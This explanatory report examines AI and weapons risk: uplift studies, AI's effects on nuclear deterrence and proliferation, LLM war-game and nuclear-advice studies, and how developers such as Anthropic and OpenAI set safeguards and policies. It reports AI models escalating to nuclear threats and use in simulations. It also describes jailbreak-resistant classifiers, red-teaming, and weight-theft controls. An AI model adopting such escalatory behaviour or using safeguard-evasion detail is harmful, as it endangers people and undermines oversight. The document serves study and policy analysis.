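Participants in the nuclear exercise planned only how to obtain and move nuclear material, so the exercise did not test whether a model could help anyone design, build or use a nuclear device. This scope is sensible if material is the main obstacle, and it avoids the most heavily classified subjects. But the finding of no meaningful uplift applies only to obtaining and moving material.

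The result fits the argument that physical security matters more than information. On average, technical experts gave the plans made with the model an 8% chance of success. Amazon's threshold was 17%, based on 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of highly sensitive nuclear material, 19 of which ended with the authorities recovering the material. That record could understate how often thieves succeed, because it leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. Accounting for those would raise the threshold, and the conclusion would not change because the plans already fell below 17%.

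Nobody carried out any of the plans, in this domain or the others, so the experts' scores are predictions about what would happen. Gupta and colleagues call this the study's most basic limitation. The laboratory trials in biology suggest that a better plan on paper may not lead to greater success in practice.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

Some figures differ between the paper's text and its tables. The text gives 527 participants, but the group sizes add up to 531. The paper gives 67 experts in one place, but its separate totals for technical and operational experts add up to 78. The higher total probably counts some people twice, because most of the 11 radiological experts were also among the 11 nuclear experts. Counting them once would give 67.

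The thresholds given for the reliability criterion are also inconsistent. A note to the main results gives a single threshold of 70%, while an appendix gives a separate, much lower threshold for each domain. The results match the appendix. The 70% seems to be the threshold for a different criterion, how often the model gave technical instructions at all.

A more important discrepancy affects the main finding. Amazon's rule requires a gain both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The results table records material uplift in the radiological domain, and another table describes the result as "slightly above" the threshold. But the text reports a significant gain only in plans written from scratch, and the recommendations for further work mention only that gain. Because the evidence that the result met the full rule is incomplete, the finding is best read as a warning that justified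 more work.

### Safeguards and a second test

Amazon treated it as such a warning. Before releasing the model more widely, it added training examples targeting the weaknesses the study had found and updated the content filter. It then retested the model under the same framework, and the radiological result fell below the threshold.

Gupta and colleagues don't report scores or the number of participants for this second test, so the improvement is hard to interpret. The changes probably taught the model to refuse more and the filter to block more. In that case, someone who got past the safeguards might receive as much help as before.

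Chance could also explain some of the drop. A result only slightly above a threshold may be there by luck, and a repeat will often come out lower even if nothing has changed. A smaller second study would also have been less likely to find a significant difference. Testing the original model again alongside the modified one would have shown how much of the drop the safeguards caused.

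## Could AI change the reasons to acquire or use these weapons, and does anyone test for it?

In uplift studies and red teaming, testers assume that someone already wants a weapon, but AI might also affect whether anyone wants one or is willing to use it. For nuclear weapons, both depend largely on deterrence. Nuclear-armed rivals deter each other mainly through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A government has little reason to strike first if it expects retaliation, or to launch in a hurry if it is sure its own weapons would survive an attack.

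### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

States protect some of their nuclear weapons by hiding them in submarines, and Russia and China also use mobile launchers on land. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI could make these weapons much easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could attack them and their command systems unusually fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI might help find them. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously, sensors in narrow sea passages could give warning of submarines, and algorithms could combine the data almost in real time.

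Both sides would then have a reason to act early. A state that believed it could destroy its rival's weapons might be tempted to try in a crisis. The rival, fearing this, might launch first to avoid losing them.

The argument depends on an attacker being able to find nearly everything at once. Suppose, in an invented example, that a state has ten hidden submarines and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), and a single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads for devastating retaliation. Deterrence could therefore hold even if tracking were excellent.

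Horowitz doubts that AI will remove the other obstacles. A mobile launcher would probably move before attacking forces could learn its position and strike it. Underwater drones are small and short of power, and physics limits how well they can communicate. Covering even the known passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, not just AI, would have to improve.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been nearly impossible so far because of cost, not physics. The attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the missile silos, prevent a launch on warning (firing back on sensor data before an enemy warhead has landed) and intercept whatever survived. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with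 a large lead in AI could then afford such a strike, while its rival could not afford the countermeasures.

Pimpale's own numbers don't fully support this. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defence is uneconomic until AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold cut that Pimpale predicts would only make the two prices equal.

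Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold drop would also require large savings on components and manufacturing. Pimpale expects these savings because much of a component's price comes from design and testing, but they are the less certain part of the forecast.

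Much of this disagreement is about pace. Horowitz considers AI built for particular tasks rather than a general system that speeds up all of engineering. He accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. Experts have underestimated AI progress before. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research, and Pimpale notes that OpenAI has already made discoveries in mathematics.

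Hardware takes longer to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the US formally began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. The class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI exposed a weakness in such a fleet, the owner might need years to fix it. An attacker would face similar delays in building satellites and interceptors, unless AI sped up the attacker's factories but not its rival's.

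### Fear of falling behind

AI could change incentives even if a disarming strike never becomes possible, because governments act on what they believe. Pimpale expects that major powers that doubted their deterrents would enlarge their arsenals, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also sabotage a rival's AI projects or, at the extreme, attack its data centres, which could start a war.

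AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) treats leaders' fear of falling behind in AI as a greater danger than a machine with launch authority. It notes that China has deterred the US with about 600 warheads against 3,700. A smaller arsenal can deter if enough of it would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage. Leaders may see AI differently, and if they think whoever comes second loses everything, a small gap will alarm them as much as a large one.

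They may also misjudge the gap, because they can count a rival's ships and silos by satellite but can't measure how well its AI would perform in battle. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. According to AI Frontiers, both beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The history makes the fear plausible but doesn't show how governments would respond. A state that fell behind in AI could spend more on AI, strengthen its conventional forces or form a closer alliance. A state without nuclear weapons would also risk sanctions or a preventive attack if it started a programme. Neither Pimpale nor AI Frontiers estimates how many governments would pursue nuclear weapons despite these alternatives and risks.

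Arms control could reduce the fear, but Pimpale thinks the country in the lead would have no reason to sign a treaty that helped only the other side. Horowitz is more hopeful about smaller steps, because even rivals want to avoid an accidental war. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

### Less time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI for some of their guidance, get closer before radar detects them and could cut that time to under 10 minutes. A faster conventional war could also leave leaders less time to decide. Horowitz describes the worry that a government, afraid of losing before it could make a considered decision, would let commanders launch without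 further orders.

Haste matters because warning systems make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer who trusted a newer system too much might not have questioned the alarm.

AI could also give leaders more time to think by detecting a launch sooner. Horowitz adds that armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and that some of the pessimistic arguments depend on armed forces acting against their own interests.

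Horowitz argues the outcome will depend mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. A state that is sure it could retaliate can wait and keep people in charge, while one that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may see automation as insurance. By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the US. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though it grants that AI could make decisions more rational.

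Horowitz also expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people tend to overrate a new technology. Later they may trust it too little, but with experience their expectations should come to match what it can do.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test any of this, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at an early stage. The theory is also less reassuring than it appears, because it makes safety depend on states' confidence that their weapons would survive, which better tracking would weaken. Exaggerated claims about a rival's AI could also cause a state to lose that confidence, even if its submarines were as well hidden as before.

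### A race between hiding and detecting nuclear programmes

A government considering a secret nuclear programme must weigh the risk of getting caught. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models this risk as a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it.

They give concealment a starting score of 20 and detection 50, so detection leads by 30 points. Commercial AI and other general-purpose technology then raise concealment along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve it only after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

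The gap between the scores determines the chance of detection. If *A* is concealment's score minus detection's, the chance is 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4*A*)). With detection 30 points ahead, a secret programme is almost certain to be found out. When the scores are equal, the chance is 55%, and when concealment is just 5 points ahead it is about 21%. The results therefore depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection, not on how far ahead it gets. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make detection easier as concealment improved, but the published results fit the version given here.)

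Allison and Herzog assume an average of one secret attempt every 20 years. In some runs, incentives also change, so more governments make an attempt as concealment's lead approaches and passes 40 points, and the rate can rise to four times its starting level. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Time for concealment to double at first | Usual detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Usual upgrades, incentives respond | Large, early upgrades, incentives respond |
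|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk if AI advances slowly, but makes little difference if AI advances very fast and incentives stay fixed. The 33% risk in the fast case is close to the most the model allows without more attempts. Even if concealment were far ahead from the first day, one attempt every 20 years with a 90% chance of going undetected would give a 36% chance of at least one success in a decade. The risk rises to 76% when incentives respond because there are more attempts.

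Allison and Herzog chose the size of that response themselves, based on what seemed plausible, not on precedent. Within the range they tried, it more than doubled the expected number of undetected attempts. The model therefore shows how much incentives would matter if governments reacted as assumed, but not whether governments would react that way. It also leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, and they call it a way to structure analysis, not a forecast.

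The result also depends on the ceiling on concealment, which represents physical limits such as the need for material. Allison and Herzog set it at 120, about twice the score that detection reaches with the usual upgrades. If they had set it below 50, concealment would never have overtaken detection, however fast AI improved.

They acknowledge that producing fissile material has been the easiest stage to detect, while a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. They think new technology may make less of a programme detectable. But if AI helps mainly with design and assembly, inspectors could still detect a programme at the production stage.

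AI also helps detection. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, are using it to analyse satellite images, trade records and inspection data. Allison and Herzog worry that slow procurement and disputes over sovereignty will delay these tools. In their model, when concealment is improving quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does.

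### What might change the incentives for biological weapons?

The argument about second strikes has no close equivalent for biological weapons, since no government openly relies on them to deter an attack. The incentive to acquire or use them depends more on whether attackers expect to be identified and whether they expect the attack to work.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that attribution, which AI could strengthen, can deter attacks. Their argument assumes that the attacker fears punishment. A government usually does, but a group whose members are prepared to die may not. Investigators also have to convince other governments, which would be harder if AI-generated disinformation about the attack had already spread.

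Better defences should make an attack less attractive, because a disease that health services detect early and treat quickly does less damage. But if a state could protect its own people, that could also weaken one of its reasons not to release a contagious disease, which is that the disease might spread back to them.

Suspicion can weaken treaty norms. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but set up no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. Governments therefore have to guess at one another's intentions, and much defensive research looks like weapons research. If AI suddenly advanced a rival's biological research, a government might suspect a weapons programme and start its own. But AI could also help outsiders check what the rival was doing.

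These arguments support different conclusions, and reasoning alone can't settle which effect is larger. Allison and Herzog's model doesn't help, because its assumptions about material, facilities and detection are specific to nuclear programmes.

### How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing AI's strategic effects, and both concern only nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

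The best-known figure, 95%, is easy to misread because it is a share of games, not of the turns models took. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats. In the paper it appears twice, once for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals, and once for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for a battlefield. Both times, it means 20 of 21 games.

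All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. Claude often threatened all-out war but never chose it.

No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

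Time pressure seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time available, since a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the difference can't be attributed to the deadline alone.

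Much of the motive for escalation came from the games themselves. All of them had winners and losers, and in some the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial." In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but strategists already use models for advice.

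### A benchmark for nuclear advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests that kind of advice more systematically. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, and the company Scale AI developed the benchmark, which came out in August 2026. It contains 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover whether to acquire nuclear weapons, how to respond to another state's programme and whether to cooperate on arms control.

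Jensen and colleagues varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of options shown in random order. There were no correct answers, so the benchmark measures what models tend to recommend, not how well they judge.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never recommended it.

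Those rates seem far lower than Payne's in good part because they are measured per choice rather than per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players about 31 choices in total. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, just under half of all games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap may reflect the design of Payne's games, which gave the models a contest to win and an opponent who kept escalating.

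The answers also varied between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

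The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added sentences did. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the US, whereas the added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use in their real doctrines.

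The models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99% of answers, whichever country was asking. But they also often advised against arms control, with GLM and Gemini declining to cooperate about 70% of the time. The list of options may partly explain this. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the list, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

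Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so readers can't tell whether a panel of experts would have been more cautious or more consistent. The benchmark also used models that are getting old, such as GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Advice and incentives are different things

AI Frontiers objects that studies like Payne's depend on a leader either handing the decision to a machine or following its advice against their own judgment, and that no political leader would do either. Jensen and colleagues largely accept that leaders would not hand over the decision. All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have said that humans will stay in control. But a model could influence which options staff prepare and how they describe a rival's intentions, long before a leader has to choose.

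Even a perfect measure of a model's advice would not measure a state's incentives. If AI progress frightened ten more governments into wanting nuclear weapons, the benchmark's result on acquiring weapons would stay the same, because it records the model's answers to test questions, and those governments might never consult the model. A model could also give reckless advice that every government ignored.

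AI advice might influence incentives indirectly. Jensen and colleagues warn that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the advice changes officials' decisions. Jensen and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Do developers test for strategic effects before release?

Neither study was a developer's pre-release test. Payne works at a university, and outside researchers ran the benchmark on companies' models through ordinary access. In the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, the thresholds for these weapons all concern the help a model gives people who want a weapon, not its effect on how many people want one. A developer may still have tested for strategic effects privately, or reported on them somewhere other than its policy.

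Anthropic comes closest to naming the problem. It has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development, where fast progress could upset the balance of power, but for now it evaluates models only on AI research.

Anthropic gives two reasons. AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess than the other fields. It could also speed up AI so much that all the other dangers would follow quickly, so a test of AI research might give early warning of them.

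That is a reasonable order of priorities, but the warning could fail. A state might gain a military advantage by using existing models widely in its armed forces and weapons factories, without any acceleration in AI research. A test of AI research would not detect that advantage, or a rival's mistaken fear of one.

If Anthropic started to evaluate weapons development, it would learn how much faster a country could build new weapons with its model. That would test an assumption behind Pimpale's argument, which depends on AI automating most engineering work. The evaluation would not show how other governments would react, because that would depend on which country had the model, what they believed about it and how secure they already felt. A developer can't reproduce those conditions in the weeks before a launch.

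## How does a test result change what a developer does?

The leading AI companies follow roughly the same steps each time they use test results to make a decision about a model. Staff compare the evidence with a capability threshold, then choose safeguards and test those too. Someone with authority approves the release, and the company publishes a report. A company can strengthen its safeguards without establishing that the model needs them, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

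### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added protections against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model that could give people with basic technical training significant help with CBRN weapons.

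Anthropic judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold, but the model had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to apply stronger protections to its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these substitute tasks, and some outside red teamers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Neither finding showed that a novice could build a weapon with its help, but Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only by making a convincing case that it was far enough below the threshold. The company had to show that its tests covered the most likely routes to serious harm, that the model lacked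 the necessary skills, and that people with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from it. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic couldn't make that case for Opus 4, but it could for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, which it released under ASL-2. The company also had to check whether Opus 4 needed protections stronger than ASL-3, and concluded that it didn't.

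In its announcement, Anthropic said it might remove the new protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026, it reported that it had been improving the protections ever since.

### When tests can't settle the question

Any threshold needs a default for inconclusive evidence. A model with inconclusive evidence is released with ordinary safeguards if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but it gets stronger safeguards if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

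The better default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unnecessary safeguards would do 1 unit of harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them would do 50. If the safeguards prevented all of that harm, they would be worth having whenever the chance of a dangerous model exceeded 2% (1 ÷ 50). If they prevented only half of it, the threshold would be 4%. Nobody knows the real figures, but filters do little harm compared with a weapon that could kill thousands, so even a small chance that the model is dangerous justifies them.

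This default is harder to keep when the safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for development to halt at the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Managers have a strong motive to interpret evidence as reassuring when doubt alone could stop a flagship project.

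A precautionary decision also gives outsiders little information about the model. OpenAI points out that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that a model has it. Outsiders therefore can't infer from stronger safeguards that the model was dangerous, only that the company had doubts about its safety.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

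OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, could search the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

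The evidence was mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat the other models but scored below the median expert. SecureBio also gave it ten questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison shows what web search added rather than the agent's overall lead.

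Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that rarely refused. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the model's errors could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend across its models. Its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together put a model over it. Considering the trend avoids approving a series of releases one at a time while the total risk climbs.

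The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the precaution. But NTI's *Risky Business* also raised two questions that classifying a model as High doesn't answer: how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller access, and how quickly it could detect misuse of the system.

### Who makes the decision

In both companies the chief executive has the main authority, as their 2025 policies set out.

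| Stage | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Advice | Feedback from inside and outside the company | Recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Final decision | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
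| Board | Receives the decision and the reports before release | Oversees through a committee and can reverse the decision |

Anthropic also sends its decision to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can ask for more tests or recommend against a release. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

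The people who decide whether a model is safe enough are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success. The written reports are a partial check, because directors and employees who disagree have a specific argument to challenge. Both companies let staff read at least a summary of the reports and flag suspected breaches of the policy.

If Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready, its 2025 policy allowed temporary measures, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model on dangerous subjects. If those weren't enough, the company would withdraw the model until the safeguards were in place.

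The last step is publication. Anthropic released a detailed account of the Opus 4 safeguards but withheld the attack scenarios it considered most important, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. Outsiders know that the company couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help from the model, but they can't judge whether it was worried about the right attacks.

### Layers of protection

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by function. One group limits the knowledge stored in a model, for example by removing hazardous material from its training data. This prevents the model from revealing the material to an attacker, but also from helping a vaccine researcher who needs it. The Forum doesn't recommend an ideal combination of safeguards because researchers are still studying how well they resist new attacks.

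For Opus 4, Anthropic kept the trained refusals and added classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information in real time. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that were relevant to the threat but might be legitimate. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

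The classifiers' main purpose is to resist universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a system's safeguards. Anthropic's advisers thought most of the danger lay in long projects, where a person would need a model's help repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needed 20 dangerous answers and a filter missed half of all dangerous requests. If misses were independent, the chance of getting every answer on the first try would be about one in a million (0.5²⁰). The person could try again, but each blocked request would give the company another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because if it works once it will probably keep working.

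For the same reason, Anthropic didn't set out to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

Slower monitoring systems check conversations afterwards. They are more accurate than a live filter and reveal how often it fails, but they can't stop an answer. Anthropic also pays outside testers to report universal jailbreaks and works with firms that look for them on public forums and black markets. When it learns of such a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks.

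None of these measures works if someone steals the weights. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte (an invented figure), a thief could copy them in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take almost four months, giving security staff far longer to notice.

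Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not require protection against governments that specifically targeted the company. About a week before the launch, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It argued that its weapons scenarios involve many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is plausible, but changing a standard just before having to meet it makes the standard look less like a constraint on the launch.

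### Testing the safeguards

Before it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show through red teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help. Its policy set no minimum number of red-teaming hours and no pass mark, because the right standard also depends on how quickly the company can detect and repair a breach. Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes for them.

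Counting repairs as part of the protection makes sense for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for one whose weights are published. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a model released that way may be unable to pass this kind of red teaming.

OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. Its 2025 framework calls that approach "flawed" and requires a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. A low score on a repeated test may show only that the model now refuses, not how hard the refusals are to bypass. Amazon's retest of its model after the radiological finding has this weakness. Testing each layer separately can reveal faults that the combined system hides, as it did with the missing refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

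### From promises to reports

Anthropic's original policy promised that if a model reached a threshold, the company would apply the matching safeguards. It also promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that promises less about future safeguards and more about disclosure.

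Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it estimates the overall risk from its public models and some internal ones and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". By April 2026, it had met two of these goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Those are first steps, so meeting them is little evidence of whether the harder goals are achievable.

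Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. But it thinks the industry needs more than that, probably including security that could protect model weights from government hackers. It recommends this standard to every developer but doesn't commit to meeting it alone.

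Some commitments now depend on competitors. Anthropic will, if necessary, delay development when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

"Highly capable" here refers to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would trigger neither promise to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgment.

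Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Doing so must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's reasoning is based partly on its experience with biological tests. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But those results don't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that better models are available before the trials finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but few people are persuaded by an uncertain finding.

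Anthropic's larger argument is that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The company acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. It also doubts that it could meet the highest security standards alone, citing a RAND report that describes the top level as "currently not possible".

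A pause by one company can make the world safer even if its rivals carry on. If five companies each add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of a catastrophe and one of them pauses, the total falls from 5% to 4%. The pause raises the total risk only if it leads the other four to add more than 1.25 points each on average, because they become more careless or lose the benefit of the fifth company's research.

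There is some evidence that Anthropic influences other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies built comparable filters for biological weapons. But a pause might also influence people by showing that a leading company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Nobody has tried a pause, so the size of either effect is a guess.

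Anthropic promises in its policy to keep its biological filters even though someone blocked by Claude can turn to a less protected model. It evidently believes a safeguard can be worth having even when competitors don't match it, at least when the burden is reasonable.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics object that people had relied on the old commitment. A May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, described the core idea of such policies as a promise to withhold a model that is too risky until sufficient safeguards are in place. Anyone who supported Anthropic because of that promise, or argued against regulation because companies had bound themselves, has grounds for complaint.

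Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The first version of the policy had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund think Anthropic still gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

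Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold that would trigger burdensome requirements. They welcome the risk reports and note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

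Williams and Freund's remaining concern is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or, since April 2026, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The board and the trust must approve a risk report when comparisons with competitors play a major role in the decision to go ahead. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else, for instance by requiring the board's approval for all models above a certain capability level.

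The case for honesty is strong where a company would have broken its promise anyway. But the Opus 4 decision shows that the conditional promise could work, and Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters. Those safeguards were manageable. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if they had been much more burdensome, and the new policy means this won't be tested.

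### A common standard for safeguards

Risk reports would be more useful if readers could compare them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (GovAI, 2026) recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and what the model can do once they have. It recommends a separate assessment for each major version of a product, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Developers would also explain how they will strengthen safeguards as a model improves within a single capability tier, and how new findings will change their assessment.

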